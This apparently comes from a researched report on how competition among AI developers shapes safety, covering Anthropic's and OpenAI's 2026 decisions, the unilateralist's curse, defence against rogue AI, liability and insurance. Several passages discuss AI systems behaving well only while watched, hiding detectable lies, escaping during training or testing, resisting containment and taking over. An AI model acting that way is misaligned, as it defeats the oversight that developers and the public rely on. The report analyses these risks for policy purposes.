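The acceleration matters because it is one of the policy's danger thresholds. Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects two years of progress at the earlier rate in a single year, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and if the trend seems likely to speed up further. If a normal year's progress has the same effect as training with 9 times as much compute, a year at double the rate would have the same effect as training with 81 times as much.

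In July, a month before the report, Anthropic clarified that a speedup from AI would not count toward the threshold if a slowdown elsewhere offset it. Suppose models normally gain ten points a year, progress would have fallen to five without AI's help, and AI brings it back to ten. AI has doubled the rate, but Anthropic has not crossed the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. The company argues that such a trend might well continue at the same speed, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The argument is reasonable, but the clarification makes the threshold harder to reach.

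On 5 November, METR published its separate estimate that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Nothing in this sequence shows that rivalry caused the understatement. AI's share of Anthropic's research was rising so quickly that an honest estimate could have been out of date within weeks, and the threshold had proved hard to define. A company about to sell shares might also prefer to delay bad news about risk, though some investors would welcome news of acceleration. Rivalry better explains Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment, since the company said the evidence could speed up other developers. Withholding it may be a sound precaution,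 but it makes it harder for other companies and the public to check whether Anthropic is following its rules.

Crossing the threshold brings more scrutiny but not an automatic delay. If a risk report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must now see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead of everyone, or if every competitor with such a model is demonstrably careful. Strong evidence of either would be hard to get.

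### Models held back

There is also evidence of caution. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

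Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the new model came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The organisations in Project Glasswing had also had time to repair their software before the general release.

Restricting the model cost Anthropic sales and was what a careful company would have done, but it does not show how Anthropic would behave in a close race. Its model was well ahead of the trend, so it could wait without much risk of being overtaken, like a leader with a large enough lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. Limiting access also saves compute and brings publicity. The June release is equally hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have been waiting for its safeguards to be ready, or it may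 have feared that competitors would catch up. A better test would be whether a company restricts a model when a rival already sells one that is just as dangerous.

OpenAI's conduct in August comes closer to that test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some training as well as adding the expensive monitoring, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described the pause as a competitive disadvantage. So a company in a close race accepted a disadvantage without waiting for its rival to do the same. However, it had just suffered an embarrassing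 failure, and might have been less willing to accept one if the danger had been only theoretical.

OpenAI also began rewriting the framework that month, just as a model approached the framework's highest danger level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. Companies have good reason to replace rules written for much weaker models, but a company that rewrites a rule when it is about to apply can also make it easier to satisfy. Comparing what the old and new versions would require for the same model would show whether this had happened.

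### Disputes inside the companies

Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from employees. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

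OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report is evidence of what employees believe, and of restraint so far, since the companies had not released the models. If a company released one of these models soon after a competitor released its own, without new safeguards or test results to explain the change, that would be evidence that rivalry overrides caution.

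Six weeks earlier, on 9 October, OpenAI had announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the paper on reading models' reasoning. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

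Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and it doesn't show that rivalry was the cause. Companies use strict information rules to protect technical secrets from competitors, but the same rules can also keep safety problems from outsiders who need to know about them. Judging whether OpenAI enforced its rules evenly would require knowing exactly what the researchers shared, what their jobs allowed, and how the company had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

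About five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company. The arrangement has written procedures for disputes, publication and conversations with employees. It could clarify what staff may tell an evaluator, which was part of the October dispute.

### The pressure of money

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of its stock-market filing, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. It had also committed to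 about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

A rough calculation shows what delaying a model for safety could cost Anthropic. Its revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month and was growing 47% a quarter, or about 14% a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, a one-month delay would stop growth for that month and leave later revenue about $0.8 billion a month lower than planned. One month of that shortfall is larger than the whole quarter's operating loss. The true cost would probably be smaller, because companies also grow by finding new customers for models they already have.

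OpenAI's finances are tighter. It took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company with losses this large depends on investors, who may be less willing to fund it if a competitor has the better model.

These figures show a strong motive to release models quickly, but they don't show that either company cut a particular test because of it. Rivalry is only part of the motive, since even a monopolist that had promised to spend $895 billion would be in a hurry to earn money. Competition helps to explain why the companies made such large commitments, but having signed the contracts, they have to pay even if their rivals slow down. An agreement that removed the fear of being overtaken would therefore remove only some of the pressure.

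## Why one safe system may not stop others from building risky ones

A company's safety rules bind only that company, so even if it builds a safe system, other developers can go on building risky ones. Yoshua Bengio made this argument in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, before he founded LawZero. He defined a potentially rogue AI as one that acts on its own and could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. He wrote that even if people knew how to build a safe superintelligent AI, it was unclear how they could prevent others from building rogue ones. One reader, in the discussion *Yoshua Bengio How Rogue AIs may Arise*, called this a point "in want of a champion".

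The argument has four premises:

- Several developers, and later many other people, will be able to build a system that could cause a catastrophe.
- Some of them will not use the safe method.
- The safe system and its owners may be unable to stop them.
- One dangerous system may be enough.

If any of these is false, the claim about persistence loses most of its force.

### How quickly others catch up

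Nobody knows how long it would take to copy a system of that kind, but the gaps between recent models give some idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and security, and Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

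Open-weight models are also only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open flagship models were two to six months behind when their weights came out.

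Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. Mozilla also found that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies are starting to fall behind, because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to train other models on their models' answers.

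All these figures compare released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the Axios report of much stronger internal models suggests that the true leads are longer. Still, if the pattern holds, a company that built the first safe system at some new level of ability might have less than a year before anyone with enough chips could run a similarly capable one and retrain it to pursue whatever goals they liked.

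### Why people would deploy a risky system

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) asked why anyone would release an AI that will later seek power in ways nobody intended. Developers have financial reasons not to, since nobody would buy a cleaning robot that kills cats, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith therefore doesn't expect people to deploy obviously faulty systems, but he worries about systems that are very useful and behave well in tests.

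A developer might release a dangerous system without realising it. Tests can't cover every situation the system will meet, especially in a world that is changing quickly. If being released would serve the system's goals, it also has a reason to behave well while its developer is watching. Penalising it for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. It could also escape during training or testing, before anyone decides to release it.

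Other developers might know about the danger and go ahead anyway, perhaps because they expect to make money before anything goes wrong, or to contain the problem when it does. Carlsmith compares the temptation to that of using chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic, or win an election for whoever used them, somebody would give them real influence despite the risk, and anyone who refused to use them would lose to those who did.

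A developer may also go ahead with a risky system to stop somebody worse from getting there first. Amodei (2026) gives a version of this reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. As in Tan's model of two states, a developer that trusts its own engineers more than its rivals' has a reason to hurry. But several developers can each believe they are safer than their rivals, and they can't all be right.

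Carlsmith also offers drug companies as a counterexample. They compete fiercely to be first, but regulation, legal liability and customers seem to keep them from racing to the bottom on safety. The comparison is encouraging for large AI companies, which have reputations and money to lose, but less so for open-weight models. A regulator can block a drug before it goes on sale, but someone who downloads a model can retrain it at home without anyone's approval.

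### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose that each of N developers has a chance p of building a dangerous system, and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 5%, this gives 40% for ten developers and 64% for twenty. To keep the total at 5% with twenty developers, each would have to reduce its risk to about 0.25%. N is the number of attempts rather than developers, so ten developers that each build two generations of models, with a fresh 5% risk each time, have the same total risk as twenty that each build one.

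Some developers are more careful than others, and the least careful can account for most of the danger. Suppose that nine developers each have a 1% risk and the tenth has a 30% risk. The combined risk is 36%. If the nine careful developers adopted a perfectly safe design, it would fall only to 30%. If the careless one became as careful as the others, it would fall to less than 10%. A safer design therefore reduces the risk most when the least careful developers adopt it, but they are also the least likely to want it.

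The chances are also unlikely to be independent. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train similar networks on similar data, so a method that fails for one may well fail for the rest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy, in which case each developer has a 1% risk, and a 10% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 41% risk. Each developer's overall risk is still 5%. The table compares this with the independent case for ten developers.

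| Outcome | Independent risks | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At least one dangerous system | 40% | 19% |
| At least five dangerous systems | 0.006% | 4% |

When developers share the same difficulty, it is less likely that at least one of them will build a dangerous system, but far more likely that many will. The simple formula therefore overstates the risk if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and greatly understates it if the world can survive one or two failures but not five.

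A careless company can also push its rivals to cut precautions, which raises everyone's risk. But a frightening accident at one company could make the others more careful.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, too many risky systems might get built. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each will take it if they judge that the benefits exceed the harm. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it. The action happens if even one person thinks it is worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate. The more people there are, the further above the true value that estimate is likely to be.

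The introduction of rabbits to Australia is an example. In the mid-19th century many people could have released them there, but hardly any rabbits lived in the wild. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one point. If the true value of releasing an AI model is −1, a single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release would do good. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

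Developers can correct for this without talking to each other. Each should ask what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. In one version of the model, where true values are spread around zero, four developers do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1. The chance of a release worth −1 then falls from 50% to 9%, while a release worth +1 still happens 94% of the time. But if even one of the four ignores the rule, the chance of the bad release rises to 21%.

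Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the people who could act hold a majority vote and respect the result. Among AI developers, the vote would probably favour going ahead, because people who think building powerful AI is a bad idea tend not to start companies that build it. Letting national law decide instead helps within a country, but the decision may then fall to whichever government is most optimistic.

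The theory fits open-weight models better than it fits ordinary products. A company can switch off its own chatbot if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. However, developers see much of the same evidence, so their errors are less independent than they are in the theory. Commercial rewards make the problem worse, because they may lead a developer to release a model it thinks is slightly harmful.

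*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is usually a good thing. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have disapproved, but note that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Even if unilateral action has done more good than harm, that may be because people in the past were too obedient. For AI, the historical record has a further limitation, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

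### What a careful leader can do with its lead

Suppose a careful company builds the first safe system at a new level of ability and expects rivals to match that ability within six months. Its simplest step is to publish its method. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that other companies will copy safety techniques and responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This could spread methods that are cheap or popular with staff, but it is less likely to spread expensive ones, and it can't reach a developer who isn't trying to hire the same people. If the method also makes models more capable, publishing it helps careless rivals catch up.

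The company could instead sell the safe system so cheaply that few customers want anything else, but it would have to compete with cheaper open models. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored only three points lower on a general index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that two open Chinese models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. Matching the prices of open models would leave the company less money to spend on staying ahead. Low prices also don't attract buyers who want a system without safeguards, such as criminals and some armies.

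Using the safe system for defence is more promising. Anthropic did something like this when it let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software before similar models became widely available. Such repairs protect people even if the attacker's AI is completely misaligned, and they don't require rivals to cooperate. But this defence works only where someone can find and fix the weakness in time.

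Stopping a dangerous system directly is harder, as *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains. A security company's AI can protect its customers' computers, but it usually has no right to break into anybody else's. An AI working for the police has wider powers, but only inside one country and only after somebody breaks the law. An army's AI could act abroad, but it would risk starting a war. The owner of the dangerous system might also refuse to shut it down because they think it is safe or want it to take power. A rogue AI would not have to respect any of these limits. The defenders do have some advantages, including money, public trust and help from the authorities.

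A safe system without agency, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, might identify a dangerous project and advise people on how to respond, but it could not stop the project by itself. The leader would still need people or institutions with the power to act on the system's advice.

Finally, the company could press for laws that bind everyone. Amodei has proposed American legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. A national law can bind careless developers that ignore published methods and cheap products, but only within that country. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Bengio has called for international treaties as well as national rules. He rejects a world government that watches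 every citizen, because he expects such a government would care more about keeping its power than about preventing a disaster.

All of these strategies work better for a company that is ahead, which gives careful companies a reason to race. Amodei acknowledges the tension between this advantage and the fact that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic's strategy is not to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But a company that falls too far behind has less influence over its rivals, so it can't ignore how fast they move.

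### Would one failure be enough?

In Bengio's simplest scenario, the recipe for a rogue AI becomes public and one or a few people who want to destroy humanity follow it. A common reply is that the rogue AI would have to overcome people who, unlike in 2023, had many well-behaved AI systems on their side, some of them perhaps more capable than the rogue one.

Carlsmith's analysis supports part of this reply. An AI seeking power would need computers, money and secrecy, and some plans would also require laboratories or factories that are hard to hide. Other AI systems could help people detect it, and even other misaligned systems might get in its way because they had different goals. He finds it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious failures, each leading to recalls, new laws or better safety standards.

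But he warns against relying on this. A more capable system is better at predicting what people will notice, so visible failures may become rarer as the danger grows. People can also see a problem clearly and still fail to fix it. For example, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the planet is still warming.

To see how much a good defence could achieve, suppose again that each developer has a 5% risk of building a dangerous system, and that defenders have some chance of stopping each dangerous system before it causes a catastrophe. If all the chances are independent, the risk of at least one catastrophe is as follows.

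| Developers | No defence | Defenders stop half | Defenders stop nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 10% |

Even with twenty developers, a defence that stops nine in ten dangerous systems cuts the danger to less than a sixth of what it would otherwise be. This is a strong argument against the idea that a single failure must be fatal. It also means defensive work could help as much as making each developer far more careful.

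Whether defenders could do that well depends on the kind of attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends several layers of protection, but an attacker needs only one route to a takeover. Suppose each layer stops 80% of the attacks that reach it, and that computer networks have three layers while protection against engineered diseases has one. Fewer than 1% of attacks on the networks would succeed, but 20% of biological attacks would. An intelligent attacker would choose biology, so more layers of computer security wouldn't help against it. According to the post, attackers already have a strong advantage in biology.

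Defenders also need time to prepare. If open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, a company whose AI can design new vaccines may have only those months before others can use similar AI to design diseases. Testing and manufacturing the vaccines could take longer than that, even if the AI designs them quickly.

The reply is most convincing if alignment is fairly easy and the danger comes from a few careless or malicious people, because the defenders would have many trustworthy systems and few opponents. If alignment is hard, many developers may fail at it together, and some of the systems guarding against rogue AI could be misaligned themselves.

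## Incentives that reward the safer design

A careless developer can lose customers and staff, and courts can make it pay for the harm it causes. These pressures give even a selfish company some reason to build the safer design. How well they work depends mainly on who gets hurt and how soon anyone notices.

### What customers will pay for

A customer who expects a product to do $50 of damage will pay $50 less for it, so the seller gains by making it safer even if nobody sues. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economic research on when this incentive works. If products are close substitutes, a company can win customers from its rivals by being safer, and may spend more on safety than the harm justifies. Companies whose products are hard to replace behave more like monopolies and spend too little. Switching between AI models is fairly easy, so competition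 should favour the kinds of safety that customers can see.

Competition can also make safety research less profitable, because the research costs the same however many users a company has. Suppose a project costs $100 million and makes a model worth an extra $1 to each user. A company with 200 million users gains $200 million and does the research. If four companies have 50 million users each, none recovers the cost, although one shared project would still be worth twice its cost.

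A joint investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that American companies, from start-ups to some of the largest, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers.

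Airbnb did guard against one risk by running the models on American servers, which makes it much less likely that users' data will reach China. That protects Airbnb and its customers, but a company choosing a model to answer its guests has no commercial reason to consider harm to strangers. The committees describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also note that anyone can strip the safeguards from this kind of open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

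The investigation does not show that buyers would refuse to pay for safety. It concentrated on three companies that already used Chinese models, including Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, where mistakes usually do little harm. The committees also found no American open-weight model with the same price and performance, so these companies did not have to choose between two products that differed only in safety.

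The same report describes an older, more discouraging case. In 2012 another House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The danger was to the country's networks as a whole, so no single phone company had much reason to pay more to avoid it.

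Large buyers insist on some protection for themselves. According to Trout, developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance before big companies will deal with them. But buyers also want new models quickly. Anthropic warned investors that delaying or restricting a release for more testing could harm its competitive position and customer relationships (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Many of the people affected can't choose the model. An Airbnb guest, for example, is unlikely to know which model wrote the reply they receive.

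### The race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks a careful company can use competition to improve its rivals' practices. He calls this strategy the "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its detailed analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. It also shows that responsible practices are possible, and attracts people who care about them. Rivals then have to match those practices or lose talent. Amodei calls these pressures "market-like forces" and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

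His main evidence is that rivals nearly always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits say it is why they chose Anthropic. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Researchers have the power to make companies listen. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a company can lose its best people within weeks. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. But the staff used their power to restore a chief executive, and employees whose shares rise in value with each successful release may not always use it for safety.

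Amodei is also an interested party, and rivals that show "interest" in a practice may not adopt it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but worries that it rests partly on a false impression. People who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. A rival that copies a safety practice because of this mistake is still safer, but the effect would fade if companies found they could drop the practice without losing anyone.

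The strategy works best for the leading company, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company can still have some influence when it is behind, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to run the race to the top, which draws other companies into both races. That might be a fair trade if the best practices at the top were good enough, but he thinks they are "woefully inadequate". He also thinks Anthropic could set an example from second place without advancing the frontier.

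Gan's model of safety research gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. If Anthropic's lead brings each new capability three months sooner, the field has three months less safety research to draw on, which in the model makes the same capability about 30% more dangerous. The practices that Anthropic spread would then have to cut the danger by about 23% to break even. Nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree largely about which is larger.

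Anthropic's business plans strengthen the objection. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the company depends on recursive self-improvement and expects to lose to its rivals without it. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives the directors more freedom to sacrifice profit for safety, but doesn't specify how much.

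### Practices that spread and practices that did not

Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments also contributed. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, so fear of losing recruits can't be the only reason they spread.

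Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, may be a second example. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in autumn 2026, and OpenAI followed in November. But the White House Accord had called for similar steps, and OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face break-in.

Slowing down has spread much less. Anthropic did not follow when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also met resistance. Most of the leading American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

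Exceptions that apply when rivals are less careful also spread. By the spring of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had one, so a recruit could not have chosen between them on that basis.

Publishing a document or giving an evaluator a desk takes little time away from building models, whereas a company that pauses can lose its lead. The pattern fits Shlegeris's rule that developers adopt a technique when the pressure on them exceeds the inconvenience. It also means companies competing for a good reputation may favour whatever looks careful from outside. In a 2022 debate published by the AI company Conjecture, Gabriel Alfour warned that real alignment work is hard to distinguish from public relations meant to protect a company's image after a minor accident.

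### Making developers pay for the harm they do

Liability law can give companies a reason to invest in safety where reputation doesn't. In the earlier example, Alder skipped $200 million of worthwhile tests because it would pay for only a tenth of the damage from an accident. If courts would make it pay for all of the damage, the tests would be well worth the money to Alder.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. This liability claim was well suited to the courts because the authors could show which books had been copied and that Anthropic had copied them.

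A court cannot collect more than a company has. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage, Alder is worth $100 billion, and more testing would cut the chance of the accident from 3% to 1%. The testing would reduce the expected damage by $10 billion but Alder's expected loss by only $2 billion, even if the law held Alder liable for all the damage. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for all the damage it causes judgment-proof.

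Trout asked which developers would be unable to pay a $20 billion legal judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In 2025 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid, while many start-ups could not. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to raise the money from investors. Anthropic now has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, so it could pay for a $20 billion accident but not for one that did trillions of dollars of damage.

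Trout doubts that ability to pay is the main problem. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe that the race to AGI will decide the future of humanity.

A company's finances also affect how careful it is. In a model that Trout takes from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a company takes extra care if a lawsuit is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, and too little if poor profits are. Real companies seem to behave similarly, since studies have linked low profit margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries. This is worrying for the AI industry, where OpenAI's quarterly losses exceed its revenue.

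Victims also have to prove who harmed them. If they can do so only one time in ten, a company that is legally liable for all the damage it causes expects to pay for only a tenth of it, and Alder again lacks enough incentive to choose the safer design. Trout expects developers to escape liability for many harms that arise from interactions between AI agents, because it will be so hard to tell which agent was responsible. Open-weight models make it harder still to hold developers liable. A Korean bank might establish that its attacker used a DeepSeek model, but the attacker chose the target and DeepSeek is in another country.

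Proposals also differ on when a developer should have to pay. Amodei wants companies to be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and says that complying with AI laws should not excuse them. Courts would then have to decide what care was reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. Trout prefers strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes that harm people other than customers. The developer would owe damages, up to a limit, however careful it had been. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to trace the harm to the developer.

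### What insurance can add

Insurance turns a large, unlikely loss into a regular bill. If Alder has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, an insurer has to charge it at least $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save Alder $50 million a year, starting at once. A manager who expects to leave within four years has a 96% chance of leaving before an accident happens, but would still have to pay the premium every year, and so has a reason to add the safeguard.

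The bill rewards safeguards only if the insurer can tell whether Alder has them. Otherwise insurance can make things worse, since a covered company has less to fear from an accident. Trout points out that fair premiums alone wouldn't calm a race either, because a company desperate to be first would still face much the same trade-off between speed and expected damage. Insurers also have to inspect their customers, refuse to cover careless ones or pay for research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that publishes crash-test ratings. An insurer is well placed to set a minimum standard because it has no stake in which of its customers wins the race.

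Insurers are now withdrawing cover for AI. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them as preparing to exclude it from their policies. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability cover. Standard policies already offered little cover for catastrophes, since they exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident.

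Trout therefore proposes that governments require the few major developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer, and none could use one it owned alone. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to want the others inspected. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an obvious interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research. But the proposal addresses the right problem, because developers won't buy this cover voluntarily if they expect never to pay for the damage.

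### Costs that the law imposes on everyone

A law can remove the disadvantage of being careful by making careless companies bear the same cost. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal deployment. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

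The EU's AI Act requires more and covers general-purpose models above a lower threshold, normally 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models for serious risks to the public, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Together, these laws impose the burden of testing, security and reporting on all the large developers they cover. Suppose that Birch spends six weeks testing each model while Alder spends none, and that Birch's safer design also takes two months longer to train. If the law makes Alder run the same tests, Birch's delay relative to Alder falls from about three and a half months to two. Neither law requires Alder to use the safer design, keep its model's reasoning readable or wait for a better method. Birch still bears that part of the alignment tax alone, which is usually the larger part.

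California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or 11 days' worth. A fine as large as the EU's might outweigh the gain from skipping a week of tests, but probably not the gain from being first with a much better model.

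### Which dangers these incentives cover

Trout sorts accidents by who is harmed and by how large and frequent they are. The examples in the table are Trout's, while the last column combines the evidence on customers, courts and insurers.

| Who is harmed | Kind of accident | Example | Pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice | Strong, because customers notice and can switch |
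| Customers | Rare, with over $100 million of damage | A coding agent's mistake shuts down a major platform | Moderate, because big customers can sue but can't easily judge the risk beforehand |
| Other people | Small and frequent | A model reproduces copyrighted text | Moderate, because it depends on the courts |
| Other people | Rare, with over $100 million of damage | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Weak |

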